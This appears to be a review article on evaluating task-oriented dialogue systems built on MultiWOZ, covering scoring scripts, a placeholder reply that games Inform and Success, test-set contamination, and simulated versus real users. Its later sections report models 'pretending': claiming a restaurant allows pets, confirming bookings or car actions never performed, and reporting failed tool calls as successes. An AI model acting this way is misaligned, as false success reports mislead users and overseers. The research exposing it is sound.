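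Nekvinda and Dušek scored all 13 systems again with one script, using the first rule in the table. They also calculated a lenient version that combined several of the more generous choices. These are the Success rates of eight of the systems:

| System | Correct dialogue state supplied | Published | Re-evaluated | Lenient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UBAR | No | 81.8 | 70.3 | 75.0 |
| SOLOIST | No | 72.9 | 72.4 | 76.2 |
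| AuGPT | No | 72.9 | 60.5 | 62.4 |
| DAMD | No | 60.4 | 47.6 | 63.0 |
| UniConv | Yes | 76.3 | 58.7 | 60.1 |
| SFN | Yes | 72.1 | 82.3 | 87.0 |
| HDSA | Yes | 68.9 | 79.4 | 83.2 |
| LAVA | Yes | 94.8 | 93.5 | 95.9 |

SOLOIST and AuGPT had identical published scores but were 12 points apart under the common script. UBAR fell from nine points ahead of SOLOIST to two points behind, because its original evaluation had used some of the correct answers. SFN and HDSA, however, each gained about ten points. Inconsistent scripts therefore make published scores incomparable, raising some and lowering others.

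Nekvinda and Dušek's common script allows a fair comparison between systems, and they released it for others to use. The re-evaluated scores are still not an exact measure of the systems' quality, because the script fails some of the wizards' own successful dialogues. Nekvinda and Dušek also had only one set of outputs per system, so they could not test whether small differences were due to chance.

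Comparisons were still difficult four years later. In *clem:todd*, Chalamalasetti, Hakimov and Schlangen (2025) wanted to compare recent systems built on language models, but the four candidates had published results on three different versions of MultiWOZ. They got two of the systems to run in their framework, but a third kept producing errors and the public code for the fourth was incomplete. They tested on the 117 of the 1,000 test goals that ended in a booking, so their scores are not comparable with earlier ones.

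### A reply made only of placeholders

A shared script makes scores comparable, but it can still reward the wrong thing. In *Using Textual Interface to Align External Knowledge*, Wu, Alnuhait and colleagues (2023) ran Nekvinda and Dušek's script on a system that answers every user turn with the same six placeholders, for a name, phone number, address, postcode, reference number and ID.

| Replies | Source of the dialogue state | Inform | Success |
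| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KRLS, the best trained system of four | Predicted | 89.2 | 80.3 |
| Six placeholders | Predicted | 89.2 | 88.9 |
| MarCo, the best trained system of three | Correct state supplied | 94.5 | 87.2 |
| Human wizards | Correct state supplied | 93.7 | 90.9 |
| Six placeholders | Correct state supplied | 92.5 | 92.3 |

The fixed reply beats every trained system on Success and, when given the correct dialogue state, also beats the human wizards. The scoring script takes the offered restaurant from the dialogue state and needs only a name placeholder in the reply. The reply's other placeholders cover almost anything the user might request. The scores therefore measure the state tracker. In the first comparison, Wu and colleagues borrowed that tracker from another trained system.

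BLEU offers some protection against the fixed reply. Inform and Success would contribute 89.05 points to its combined score, against 84.75 for KRLS. KRLS would therefore score higher overall if its BLEU score were more than 4.3 points higher, and the fixed reply's BLEU score should be close to zero because it is a bare list of placeholders. The more realistic danger is a system that writes fluent sentences but adds a few details nobody asked for, which could raise its Success score without lowering its BLEU score much.

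Placeholders also hide whether the details fit together. HDSA had the highest published BLEU score of the 13 systems Nekvinda and Dušek compared, but when Wu and colleagues filled in the actual names and numbers, it scored lower than the other three older systems they tested.

They also had one worker hold 21 conversations with each of several complete systems, using goals from MultiWOZ. MTTOD has a published Success rate of 76.5, but its better version satisfied the goal in 10 of the 21 conversations. The sample is small and this version used a different underlying language model, but the worker also recorded whether the system contradicted the database, which the script cannot detect.

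Wu and colleagues urged researchers to stop reporting Inform and Success until someone found a better measure, but the advice had little effect. *Enhancing Large Language Model Induced Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems Through Look-Forward Motivated Goals* (2023) repeats their criticism and still reports both scores for its own system, alongside a new test with a simulated user.

### Language models that may have seen the test

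MultiWOZ has been freely available online since 2018, so a language model's web training data may include the test dialogues, and perhaps their labels. Such contamination would raise the model's scores, because it could reproduce memorised answers instead of inferring them from the dialogue.

Researchers have also given the test set directly to language models. In January 2023, Heck, Lubis and colleagues put all 1,000 test dialogues of version 2.1 through ChatGPT's free website for their paper *ChatGPT for Zero-shot Dialogue State Tracking* (2023). In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024), Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues looked for similar cases in 212 papers that had tested OpenAI's models. They found 90 in which researchers had used the website, where OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on what people typed. They calculated that these papers had exposed more than 95% of the test sets of versions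 2.1 and 2.4, and between 5% and 50% of the test set of version 2.2. The versions share most of their text, so most of the 2.2 test set was probably exposed through the other two.

This is evidence of exposure, but OpenAI may never have trained a model on those conversations, and people who paste in a test dialogue often leave out the labels. Balloccu and colleagues argue that the dialogues could help a model even without labels, because researchers usually send instructions for the task with them. In Heck and colleagues' test, ChatGPT's joint goal accuracy was only 31.5%, which suggests that it hadn't memorised the labels by then. Heck and colleagues still say that they cannot rule out earlier exposure, and their result doesn't show whether later models have memorised the labels.

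Contamination is hard to detect without access to a model's training data. The usual method is to ask the model to reproduce examples from a dataset, but Balloccu and colleagues note that some models have filters that stop them from repeating their training text. A model can also benefit from training on a dialogue without being able to reproduce it. Current models have probably been trained on at least some of MultiWOZ, but how much this adds to their scores is unknown. Testing them on Qian and colleagues' version of the test set, which replaces the names, would be a partial check, although that version has itself been public since 2021.

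## What is lost when the user's turns are fixed in advance

In MultiWOZ's standard test, the user's messages all come from the recording, so the user cannot react to the system. Perfect labels and one agreed script would not change this. If the system asks something the wizard didn't ask, it gets no answer unless a later message happens to contain one.

### The wizard's replies or the system's own

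At each turn, the system also needs the earlier conversation. Researchers can fill in the clerk's side with the wizard's replies or the system's own. Let $u_t$ be the recorded user message at turn $t$, $a_t$ the wizard's reply, $g_t$ the system's reply, and $\hat{u}_t$ a message from a user who has read what the system wrote.

| Test | What the system sees before its third reply |
| --- | --- |
| Recorded user, wizard's replies | $u_1, a_1, u_2, a_2, u_3$ |
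| Recorded user, system's own replies | $u_1, g_1, u_2, g_2, u_3$ |
| Interactive evaluation | $u_1, g_1, \hat{u}_2, g_2, \hat{u}_3$ |

A history with the wizard's replies is always coherent, because people wrote it. But using it removes each of the system's mistakes before the next turn. Suppose that, on recorded histories, 95% of a system's replies are free of mistakes serious enough to ruin a booking. Only $0.95^7$, or about 70%, of its seven-turn conversations would then be free of them, and fewer if one mistake makes the next more likely.

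*Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?* (Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) includes a conversation in which a system misses the price range that a simulated user wants for a hotel, then answers a request for the postcode with "Thank you for using our services". The user asks twice more, and the system wishes it a good day. If the test had used the wizard's replies in the dialogue history instead of the system's own, the postcode would have appeared there after the first request, and the test would have recorded one bad reply.

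Yang, Li and Quan (2020), in *UBAR*, argue for keeping the system's own replies in the history, since a deployed system has no wizard's replies to read. They scored their system, UBAR, with different histories:

| Earlier dialogue states | Earlier moves and replies | Inform | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Wizard's | 88.4 | 76.6 |
| Correct | UBAR's own | 95.4 | 82.3 |
| UBAR's own | UBAR's own | 95.4 | 80.7 |

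Supplying the correct earlier states raised Success by 1.6 points, presumably by hiding some of UBAR's tracking errors. Supplying the wizard's replies as well lowered it by 5.7 points. Yang and colleagues explain the drop with the example of a user who wanted a four-star hotel with free parking. The wizard named a hotel, but UBAR asked about the price range or area. The recorded user then asked to book the hotel. UBAR named a hotel at this point if the dialogue history contained its own question, but if the wizard's reply had replaced that question, UBAR treated the hotel as already named and never mentioned one, so it failed to inform the user.

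### Policy mismatch

Using the system's own replies avoids that problem, but the recorded user is still answering the wizard. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?*, call this policy mismatch. In their example, a user wants Indian food. The wizard says there are five Indian restaurants and asks about the price range, and the user answers "Expensive would be great." If the system being tested instead asks which area of town the user prefers, it gets the same answer.

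The system asked a reasonable question. It can still record the price range, but it now has to continue a conversation that makes no sense. In another example, the system asks where a taxi should pick the user up, and the user replies that they want to arrive by 12:45.

Such mismatches are probably common, because a clerk often has several good moves available. In *Task-Oriented Dialog Systems that Consider Multiple Appropriate Responses under the Same Context*, Zhang, Ou and Yu (2019) looked for MultiWOZ turns that had the same domain, dialogue state, search results and type of user message. Wizards had made different moves in these matching situations, so the researchers trained their system, DAMD, on the alternatives as well as the recorded move. In a recorded-turn test, however, the user's next message suits only one of these moves.

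Cheng and colleagues also measured the word overlap between the wizards' replies and those of MTTOD, a system based on the language model T5. Its average BLEU score was 19.47, but 4,686 of its 7,372 replies (64%) scored below 1. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign of policy mismatch, but it is a weak one, because a reply that makes the same move as the wizard's in different words can score close to zero if the two share no run of four words.

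Their better evidence comes from a classifier they trained to distinguish consecutive messages from random pairings. It gave conversations from recorded-turn tests an average coherence score of about 83%, compared with 93.1% for the original human dialogues. Conversations with a simulated user scored between 95.9% and 97.1%. They are unlikely to have been more coherent than conversations between people, so the classifier probably also gives higher scores to predictable conversations.

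### A simulated user in place of the recording

Cheng and colleagues built this simulated user from a small version of T5 and trained it on the tourists' side of MultiWOZ. It works as follows:

1. It receives a user goal from MultiWOZ and the conversation so far.
2. It chooses a move, such as asking for a phone number, and writes a message.
3. After the system replies, a tracking step removes the parts of the goal that the two have dealt with.
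4. It continues with what remains, until nothing is left, one side ends the conversation, or the conversation reaches a limit on its length.

They then tested three systems with both kinds of user. In the recorded-turn tests, the history contained the systems' own replies.

| System | Inform, recorded turns | Inform, interactive | Success, recorded turns | Success, interactive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
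| MTTOD | 94.30 | 94.00 | 85.40 | 91.00 |
| UBAR | 91.90 | 95.10 | 82.80 | 92.00 |
| PPTOD | 92.00 | 91.50 | 79.90 | 86.20 |

MTTOD failed 14.6% of recorded users but only 9% of simulated ones, a drop of more than a third. Cheng and colleagues write that interactive results were better for all the systems, but Inform fell slightly for MTTOD and PPTOD. The systems mostly improved at giving the requested details. For MTTOD, the share of dialogues counted towards Inform that also counted towards Success rose from about 91% to 97%.

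Removing the mismatch probably explains part of this. Another likely reason is that the simulated user tracks what it still needs, so it can repeat a question the system ignored. Real customers can do that too, so here the recorded turns seem to have made the systems look worse than they were.

The ranking also changed. MTTOD led UBAR by 2.6 points on recorded turns but trailed it by 1 point when tested interactively. A one-point difference on a test of about 1,000 dialogues could easily be due to chance, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that these systems hardly differ.

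### Whether MultiWOZ is solved

Cheng and colleagues then trained MTTOD and the simulated user together by reinforcement learning. The two held conversations on goals from the training set, and both received a reward of 1 if the user's goal was met and 0 otherwise. Training alternated between them, with one fixed while the other learned. Over five runs, the pair averaged an Inform rate of 98.04% and a Success rate of 97.10%. The researchers suggest that MultiWOZ may already be solved, and that the evaluation method had been lowering scores.

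However, the simulated user had learned from MultiWOZ's cooperative tourists and was then rewarded for successful conversations. It could increase its reward by becoming easier to serve, for example by phrasing requests in whatever way MTTOD handled best. The reported results pair the retrained system only with the retrained user, so they do not show how much of the 6.1-point gain in Success came from a better system. Testing the retrained MTTOD with the original simulated user would have helped to separate improvements in the system from changes in the user.

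The joint training also made the replies worse. In one conversation, MTTOD gives the postcode of a restaurant called Cote as "Cote is cb21uf". Inform and Success don't penalise such wording.

The simulated user also behaves oddly. In one conversation from before the joint training, the user asks for an expensive French restaurant. The system says that three restaurants match and offers to book a table. The user declines and asks for the postcode and phone number, although neither side has named a restaurant. A real customer would surely want the name first, yet the classifier gave this exchange a coherence score of 98.7%.

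The experiment does show that systems can meet nearly all of MultiWOZ's goals when the user cooperates this well. Cheng and colleagues likewise claim only that the dataset is well solved in their interactive setting, and say that they did not explore harder ones.

### Components, whole systems and people

Takanobu and colleagues had already compared tests of separate components with tests of whole systems. They assembled systems from different modules and gave each the same 1,000 goals. Their simulated user followed handwritten rules and counted a conversation as a failure if it exceeded 20 turns. In each pair below, the two systems differ only in the component named:

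| Component | Score on its own | Success of the whole system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tracker: TRADE | Joint goal accuracy 48.62 | 22.4% |
| Tracker: SUMBT | Joint goal accuracy 46.65 | 27.8% |
| Reply writer: SCLSTM, a neural network | BLEU 51.6 | 43.0% |
| Reply writer: picks a recorded sentence | BLEU 33.1 | 80.9% |

The component with the higher score produced the worse system both times, and the difference was very large for the components that write replies. Takanobu and colleagues suggest that leaving out or adding details does more harm than unusual wording, which seems right, since a user can't proceed without the details.

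Interactive testing also lowered some scores a lot. DAMD's Success rate fell from 60.4% on recorded turns to 48.5% with this simulated user, and that of TSCP, another complete system, fell from 45.3% to 11.8%. Cheng and colleagues found gains instead, but the two studies used different simulated users and scoring rules, so they don't provide a standard correction for recorded-turn scores.

Mistakes do seem to accumulate in longer tasks. DAMD succeeded in 65% of tasks with one domain, 34% with two and 12% with three. If it had a 65% chance of success in each domain, independently of the others, it would succeed in about 42% of tasks with two domains and 27% with three. The limit of 20 turns may account for some of the shortfall.

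For five systems, Takanobu and colleagues also had 100 paid workers each hold a conversation and judge whether the task had succeeded:

| System | Success, simulated user | Success, people | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate modules, mostly handwritten rules | 80.9% | 62% | 0.57 |
| DAMD | 48.5% | 23% | 0.55 |
| LaRL with a rule-based tracker | 47.7% | 23% | 0.53 |
| LaRL with SUMBT | 40.4% | 14% | 0.46 |
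| SUMBT with handwritten rules | 27.8% | 27% | 0.72 |

They describe the correlations as moderate and consider simulated users a valid substitute for people early in development, although simulated users greatly overestimate success. Each correlation is for a single system, so it apparently measures whether simulated users and people succeeded on the same tasks, but it doesn't show whether the two groups would rank the systems in the same order.

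The two Success columns answer that question better. Their correlation across the five systems is 0.84, but without the system in the top row it is −0.30. The simulated user identified the best system but was little help in ranking the other four. (With 100 people per system, the human results have margins of error of roughly 7 to 10 points, so the true order of those four is also uncertain.)

Takanobu and colleagues attribute the lower results with human users to people's more varied language. One worker, for instance, asked twice whether the system had really booked seven seats. These workers may still have had an easier time than real customers would, because the researchers had replaced any goal that no database entry could meet.

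Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues (2022), in *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested four systems in all three ways. They used a rule-based simulated user, and then paid workers who held 400 conversations with each system and reported whether they had achieved their goal. The table gives Success rates:

| System | Recorded turns | Simulated user | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
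| LAVA | 94.8% | 40.0% | 63.25% |
| HDSA | 74.5% | 25.9% | 55.25% |
| LAVA+PLAS | 73.4% | 45.3% | 63.0% |
| AuGPT | 67.2% | 83.3% | 90.75% |

AuGPT came last on recorded turns and first with people, by more than 27 points. Success on recorded turns correlated at −0.46 with human success, compared with 0.99 for success with the simulated user. With only four systems, the negative correlation could easily have arisen by chance, but these results give no sign that recorded turns predict which system people will find most successful.

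This reversal has other causes besides policy mismatch. LAVA's developers had trained it to maximise Success on recorded turns, which partly explains its 94.8%. LAVA and HDSA also received the correct dialogue state on recorded turns, but in live conversations they depended on an added tracker with a joint goal accuracy of only 52%. AuGPT tracked the state itself in both settings, and its Success rate rose by 16 points with the simulated user and by 23.5 points with people. This supports the view that recorded turns can underrate a system, although the rise with people may be overstated, because workers may not have noticed if AuGPT gave them a wrong address.

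People also reported more success with all four systems than the simulated user did, whereas Takanobu and colleagues mostly found the reverse. Testing with a simulated user can therefore underestimate a system's success as well as overestimate it.

### Departures from the human agent

A fixed history could still help researchers judge single replies if they knew which departures from the human agent's replies were mistakes. In *The Behavior Gap*, Baidya, Das and Gao (2025) compared language models with human agents on MultiWOZ, SpokenWOZ and a private set of customer support calls to a software company. They avoided simulated users because errors in the simulation could build up over a conversation. At each turn, the model read the recorded conversation so far, including the human agent's replies, and wrote the next reply.

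GPT-4o then labelled the moves, such as informing, requesting or recommending, in the model's reply and the human's. Baidya and colleagues treated the human's moves as correct and defined the behaviour gap as 1 minus the F1 score. The gap was largest on the support calls, where even the best model had an F1 of 0.464 for moves and 0.139 for its use of tools, such as looking something up or transferring the call.

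These figures measure disagreement, which is not always error. The labels for MultiWOZ record the type of move but not its content. If a system asked about the area when the wizard asked about the price range, it would count as agreeing, since both made a request. If it instead recommended a good restaurant straight away, it would count as disagreeing, even if the customer was happy with it. GPT-4o's labels matched MultiWOZ's own with an F1 of only 0.771, so some of the measured gap is probably labelling error. The correlation of 0.963 between task complexity and the gap is based on only three datasets.

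Baidya and colleagues tested whether the departures matter. When they told the model which types of move the human had made, its replies to the support calls received grades 22.4% higher on average. Telling it which tools the human had used raised the grades by 26.3%. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the model's behaviour and measured the result. It suggests that many of the departures were worse than what the human did.

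But the human's choice can also give away information. Telling the model that the human transferred the call reveals that the problem probably needed another department. GPT-4o also graded each reply as part of a conversation that the human agent had shaped, with no evidence of how the customer would have reacted to the model's reply.

Some departures are mistakes whatever the user says next, such as UBAR's question about cuisine after the user had said it didn't matter, or a phone number that contradicts the database. Whether other departures are mistakes depends on the user. Recommending a restaurant before asking about the area saves time if the user likes it and wastes a turn if they don't, and a recorded dialogue can't show which would have happened.

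Lubis and colleagues tried to estimate such consequences from the recordings. They trained a program called a critic to predict a conversation's eventual success from the history, the user goal and a proposed reply. If $s_t$ is the situation at turn $t$ (the user's message and the dialogue state, with earlier turns as context), $r_t$ is the reward, which is 1 at the end of a successful dialogue and otherwise 0, and $\pi$ is the system under test, training moves the critic's estimate $Q$ towards

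$$Q(s_t, a_t) \approx r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, \pi(s_{t+1}))$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. In words, a reply is worth its immediate reward plus the value of what the system would do next. The history always contains the wizard's replies, so it stays coherent. The critic's ratings had a correlation of 0.755 with human success, again over only four systems. Its weakness is that it learns from the moves that wizards made, so its estimate for a very different move is largely guesswork.

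### Fixed turns checked against real users

One clear advantage of fixed turns is that every system faces the same user. A simulated user can react differently to two systems for reasons unrelated to their quality. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) limits this problem in a benchmark of everyday requests whose requirements change during the conversation. Fixed rules determine the user's next action from what the assistant's reply achieved, and a language model only puts that action into words. Two replies with the same effect should therefore get the same reaction.

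For some questions, fixing the user's turns is the better choice. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replays finished conversations to measure how a model's own earlier messages affect its final answer. If the user's messages changed too, it would be hard to tell which change caused the effect. The paper states that its results leave out how users would have adapted.

A fixed test can even predict how real users will behave, if researchers first check its predictions against what users actually do. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) did this at Meta for an assistant in public use, in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*. They cut off 4,832 logged conversations at a turn where the next reply mattered, had each version of the assistant write that reply, and used a classifier to predict whether the user would come back within six hours. They compared these predictions with live experiments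 that gave different users different versions.

The classifier's raw score was poor at predicting significant changes in engagement. Over 113 comparisons between versions, its F1 was 34.3%, and in 31 cases it predicted the wrong direction of change. Li and colleagues then applied a correction, fixed before those experiments began, that converted differences in the test's scores into expected differences among real users. The F1 rose to 81.1%, with no predictions in the wrong direction. Agreement was lower when the two versions were similar in capability, as systems at the top of a leaderboard usually are.

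A customer might come back within six hours because the booking was wrong, so engagement is not the same as task success. The method could in principle use completed bookings instead of engagement, but it needs a service with real customers, which MultiWOZ does not have.

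## Users who ask for things the system cannot do

Because of user familiarity bias, no tourist's goal in MultiWOZ involves asking whether a restaurant allows dogs. In *Revealing User Familiarity Bias in Task-Oriented Dialogue via Interactive Evaluation*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2024) tested how a system trained on such data handles users who do ask questions like this.

MultiWOZ's impossible goals give systems some practice in saying that no restaurant serves a certain food. That reply is correct because the database lists every restaurant's cuisine. If a user asks whether a restaurant allows dogs, the correct reply is that the system doesn't have that information, but a system can reach top Inform and Success rates without ever giving that reply.

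Kim and colleagues illustrate the danger with an invented conversation in which a user asks for a gluten-free restaurant that allows dogs. The system records the price as "free", ignores the dog, and offers an Italian restaurant that supposedly matches the request.

### Closed and open goals

To measure the effect, Kim and colleagues recruited 20 employees of a technology company and asked each to hold five conversations with GALAXY, which was one of the best systems on the official leaderboard. GALAXY was trained on MultiWOZ 2.1 among other datasets.

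Ten participants received closed goals, which were MultiWOZ's own goals for restaurants and hotels. The other ten received open goals, which combined part of a MultiWOZ goal with up to two unsupported requests. To find such requests, the researchers gave the language model InstructGPT the beginning of a travel goal to complete, then selected by hand the requests that MultiWOZ does not cover. In their example, the generated goal was to find a hotel near public transport with good reviews from past guests.

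Both groups saw their goals as structured lists, so they had no sentences to copy. If GALAXY answered wrongly, they repeated the request up to twice. If it could not help, they could continue with a goal of their own.

After each conversation, participants reported whether they had finished it and whether they had run into any significant inconvenience. Kim and colleagues scored a trouble-free ending as 0, a normal ending with some inconvenience as 1, and a conversation the participant broke off as 2. One conversation with an open goal is missing because of a technical fault.

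| Ending | Closed goals | Open goals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trouble-free (0) | 24 | 4 |
| Finished with some inconvenience (1) | 18 | 22 |
| Broken off (2) | 8 | 23 |
| Total | 50 | 49 |
| Mean severity | 0.68 | 1.39 |

The second and third rows can be calculated from the others. With closed goals, 26 conversations had trouble and the severity scores add up to $0.68 \times 50 = 34$, so eight of the 26 must have scored 2.

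Some people are more easily annoyed than others, so five conversations with the same person are not independent. Kim and colleagues therefore used a mixed-effects model, which estimates the effect of the goal while allowing for each participant's usual level of trouble. The difference of 0.71 was statistically significant (p = 0.002). They describe the result as catastrophic failure, with significant issues in 92% of open-goal conversations. That description is a little strong, because almost half of those 45 conversations still reached a normal ending.

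Participants had trouble in 26 of the 50 closed-goal conversations, even though they had MultiWOZ's own goals. Another system of that period had reached an Inform rate of 98% in interactive tests with a simulated user. The two figures measure different things, and a participant could report an inconvenience in a conversation that still met the goal. But participants also did things that a trained simulated user might not. One asked whether an Indian restaurant had a table on Wednesday at 15:45, and GALAXY booked it without being told to. The participant then said their companion wanted to go on Thursday instead.

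Participants had no less trouble in their later conversations than in their first (p = 0.85). Kim and colleagues infer that people do not learn a system's limits within five attempts. The design makes this hard to judge, because real customers could stop making unsupported requests once they learned that GALAXY couldn't handle them, but the open-goal group had to keep making them regardless.

### Pretending

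In one of the open-goal conversations, a participant asked whether the restaurant Wagamama was pet-friendly. GALAXY said that it was, although it had no information about pets, and offered to book a table. The participant accepted. Kim and colleagues say a system is "pretending" when it claims to have met a request it cannot handle or gives an answer it cannot check.

They sorted GALAXY's faulty replies into six types:

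| Type of error | Closed goals | Open goals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Irrelevant reply | 14.6% | 23.4% |
| Contradicts an earlier reply | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Needless repetition | 4.8% | 6.6% |
| Awkward or ungrammatical | 4.8% | 3.7% |
| Pretending | 2.4% | 23.6% |
| Other | 2.9% | 2.7% |

The paper does not state what these are percentages of. They can't be shares of the faulty turns, because the columns add up to only 33.7% and 65.8%, or of conversations, because 2.4% of 50 is not a whole number. They are probably shares of all turns, each consisting of a user's message and GALAXY's reply. The open-goal conversations averaged 10.53 turns, so GALAXY pretended about 120 times in 49 conversations, or roughly two and a half times in each. With closed goals, it pretended about 11 times in 50 conversations.

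Most of the other errors are obvious to the user. When a participant asked about a guesthouse's cancellation policy and GALAXY promised to work on the booking, the participant could see that something had gone wrong. But a false answer about dogs seems helpful, and the customer doesn't discover the error until they arrive with the dog.

Kim and colleagues report that participants did not identify pretending as an inconvenience. This is hard to reconcile with an appendix in which they cite participants' comments as showing that many had received pretended answers. The feedback form had no box for pretending, only a space for comments. Some of the four trouble-free open-goal conversations may therefore have included false answers. The same problem affects any evaluation that relies on users' satisfaction or their own reports of success, including the tests with paid workers that researchers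 have used to check MultiWOZ scores.

### How far the result generalises

The experiment had only ten people in each group, and participants differed significantly in how much trouble they reported. Most had a master's degree or a doctorate, and only three were native speakers of English, the language of the conversations. One author labelled the errors in the full set after the team had agreed on the categories, so the pretending rates depend largely on one person's judgement. Still, the rates differ by a factor of ten, too large a gap for a few disputed labels to explain.

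GALAXY is also a small system by current standards, with 109 million parameters. Kim and colleagues argue that their findings extend to any model trained on data collected in a similar way. That may be true of models that learned to converse mostly from such data, but it is doubtful for current language models, which have also learned from many other kinds of text.

The requests themselves seem realistic, even though a language model suggested them. Their frequency is another matter, because the researchers put them into the open goals by design. If a share $q$ of real conversations were like the open-goal ones and the rest like the closed-goal ones, the trouble-free share would be about

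$$0.48(1-q) + 0.08q = 0.48 - 0.40q$$

The figure is 44% if one in ten conversations includes unsupported requests and 38% if one in four does. The experiment shows how badly GALAXY handled these requests, but a company would need its own records to know how much that matters.

### GPT-4 Turbo's answer about the dog

Kim and colleagues also gave GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old, some of the conversations that had gone wrong. The model first chose a move from GALAXY's list, such as informing or recommending, and then wrote a reply. It did better than GALAXY on most of the errors. When asked about the cancellation policy, it replied that it was sorry but had no information.

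However, GPT-4 Turbo said that Wagamama did not allow pets inside, which is the opposite of GALAXY's answer and equally unfounded. The researchers blame both overconfidence and the list of moves, which they consider too limited for unusual requests. The list can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4 Turbo said it did not know the cancellation policy under the same set-up.

Some of GPT-4 Turbo's supposedly better replies may also have described actions that never happened. In one, it confirmed a table at a restaurant called Curry Prince, and in another it wrote that it had cancelled a reservation. The printed prompts contain only the conversation and the chosen move, with no connection to a booking system, so the model apparently could not book or cancel anything.

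### Impossible requests in a car

More recent tests mostly use tasks other than MultiWOZ's, though researchers have also programmed simulated users to ask for unavailable services in MultiWOZ. In the tests on other tasks, researchers typically give a language model a set of tools, which are functions it can call to look something up or take an action, and then remove one it needs.

In *CAR-bench*, Kirmayr, Stappen and André (2026) test models as in-car assistants with 58 tools, while another language model plays the driver. In 90 of the tasks, they remove a tool, one of its settings or part of the information it returns, which makes the request impossible. The model passes if it admits that it can't do what the driver wants.

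In an example from Kirmayr and colleagues, a driver asks for the sunroof to be half open and the sunshade fully open if needed. The car's rules require the sunshade to be open before the sunroof opens, but the tool for opening the sunshade is missing. The assistant opens the sunroof anyway and says that the sunshade is now fully open. This is pretending in the same sense as GALAXY's answer about dogs, although the driver could see that the sunshade has not opened.

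The table shows the percentage of tasks passed, first on a single attempt and then on all three of three attempts:

| Model | Ordinary, one attempt | Impossible, one attempt | Ordinary, all three | Impossible, all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84 | 59 | 80 | 48 |
| GPT-5 | 76 | 74 | 66 | 60 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74 | 74 | 61 | 57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64 | 39 | 57 | 31 |

Claude Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5 by 8 points on ordinary tasks but trails it by 15 on impossible ones, so a benchmark without impossible requests would favour Claude. GPT-5 would have the higher overall pass rate for a company only if more than about 35% of its users' requests were impossible ($8/(8+15)$), which seems high for most services. But a false claim can do more harm than an ordinary failure, and a simple pass rate gives both the same weight.

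The models also failed in different ways. Kirmayr and colleagues attributed about 40% of GPT-4.1's failures on the impossible tasks to active fabrication, such as reporting success for an action it never took. GPT-5 more often failed in a way that a customer would find even harder to notice. In about 70% of its failures, it concealed missing information, for example by not mentioning that it had been unable to make a required weather check.

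The simulated driver also judges whether the assistant has admitted the problem, and it sometimes makes mistakes. For eight of the 90 impossible tasks, these mistakes were the only reason GPT-5 did not pass all five attempts in a separate check. The scores are therefore somewhat too low.

Newer models do better. *TRACE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 passed 73.5% of the impossible tasks on all three attempts, a higher rate than on ordinary tasks. The test can be strict. In one task that GPT-5.5 failed, a driver asked for the windscreen defroster, which under the car's rules also requires a higher fan speed, but the fan control was missing. GPT-5.5 turned on the defroster and the air conditioning and told the driver it had done so. *TRACE* calls this fabricated compliance, but what GPT-5.5 said was true, and its fault was breaking the rule without mentioning it.

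They then gave GPT-5.5 written guidance drawn from earlier successes and failures, which raised its score on every kind of task to about 94%. Much of this gain may be specific to the test, since they had developed the guidance on the same tasks. On 30 unseen tasks of all kinds, a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 70% on all three attempts with the guidance, compared with 50% without it.

### Carrying on without the tools

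In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) automatically created 1,036 impossible tasks. They had three strong models solve tasks from existing benchmarks, then removed the tools that every successful run had used. People checked a sample of 283 tasks and confirmed that 94.7% were impossible.

Each model was instructed to first judge whether the task was possible and to stop if it wasn't. GPT-5.5 still carried on in 23.5% of cases on average, and Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, in 73.9%. The tasks most like MultiWOZ's came from τ-bench, which covers customer service for a shop and an airline. On these tasks, GPT-5.5 carried on in 35.5% of cases and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 99.1%.

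A model that carries on may not be pretending, because it might try other tools and then report that it has failed. Cheng and colleagues also list how many impossible tasks each model completed correctly, and suggest that the models had memorised answers from the public benchmarks. However, these figures are the same as those for tasks on which the models carried on. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is listed as completing 106 of the 107 impossible τ-bench tasks, yet it had solved only 17% of the original ones. The list therefore seems to count every case of carrying on, whatever the outcome. The researchers read 100 of these cases and found that in 91 the model had given a final answer without using any of the required tools. Some of those answers may have come from memory, but in other cases the model was probably pretending.

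It is unclear whether more reasoning helps. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason before answering raised its score on the impossible car tasks from 32% to 41% over three attempts. In Cheng and colleagues' test, reasoning made two Qwen models carry on less often but a larger one slightly more often. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) argues that improving a model's reasoning makes it invent tools more often. Its test gives the model either no tools or an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

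### Failures reported as successes

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, measured false claims more directly. They showed each model a request together with the record of a tool that had failed, for instance because an attachment was missing. People then judged whether the reply claimed a success that the record did not support. The table gives the share of replies that did so under three sets of instructions:

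| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told to disclose limits | Fixed form for the reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The form required the model to state the status, the evidence, the limitation and the next action. The two newer models made far more false claims than Llama under ordinary instructions, so pretending does not necessarily disappear as models improve.

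The high rates come mostly from users who put certain kinds of pressure on the model. In the group of three models that included Claude and GPT, the rate under ordinary instructions was 85% when the user forced a choice between answers, and it was also high when the user wanted the failure hidden. It was close to zero when the user applied no pressure, said the matter was urgent or mentioned an expected answer. The requests also differed between these conditions, so the pressure may not explain the whole difference.

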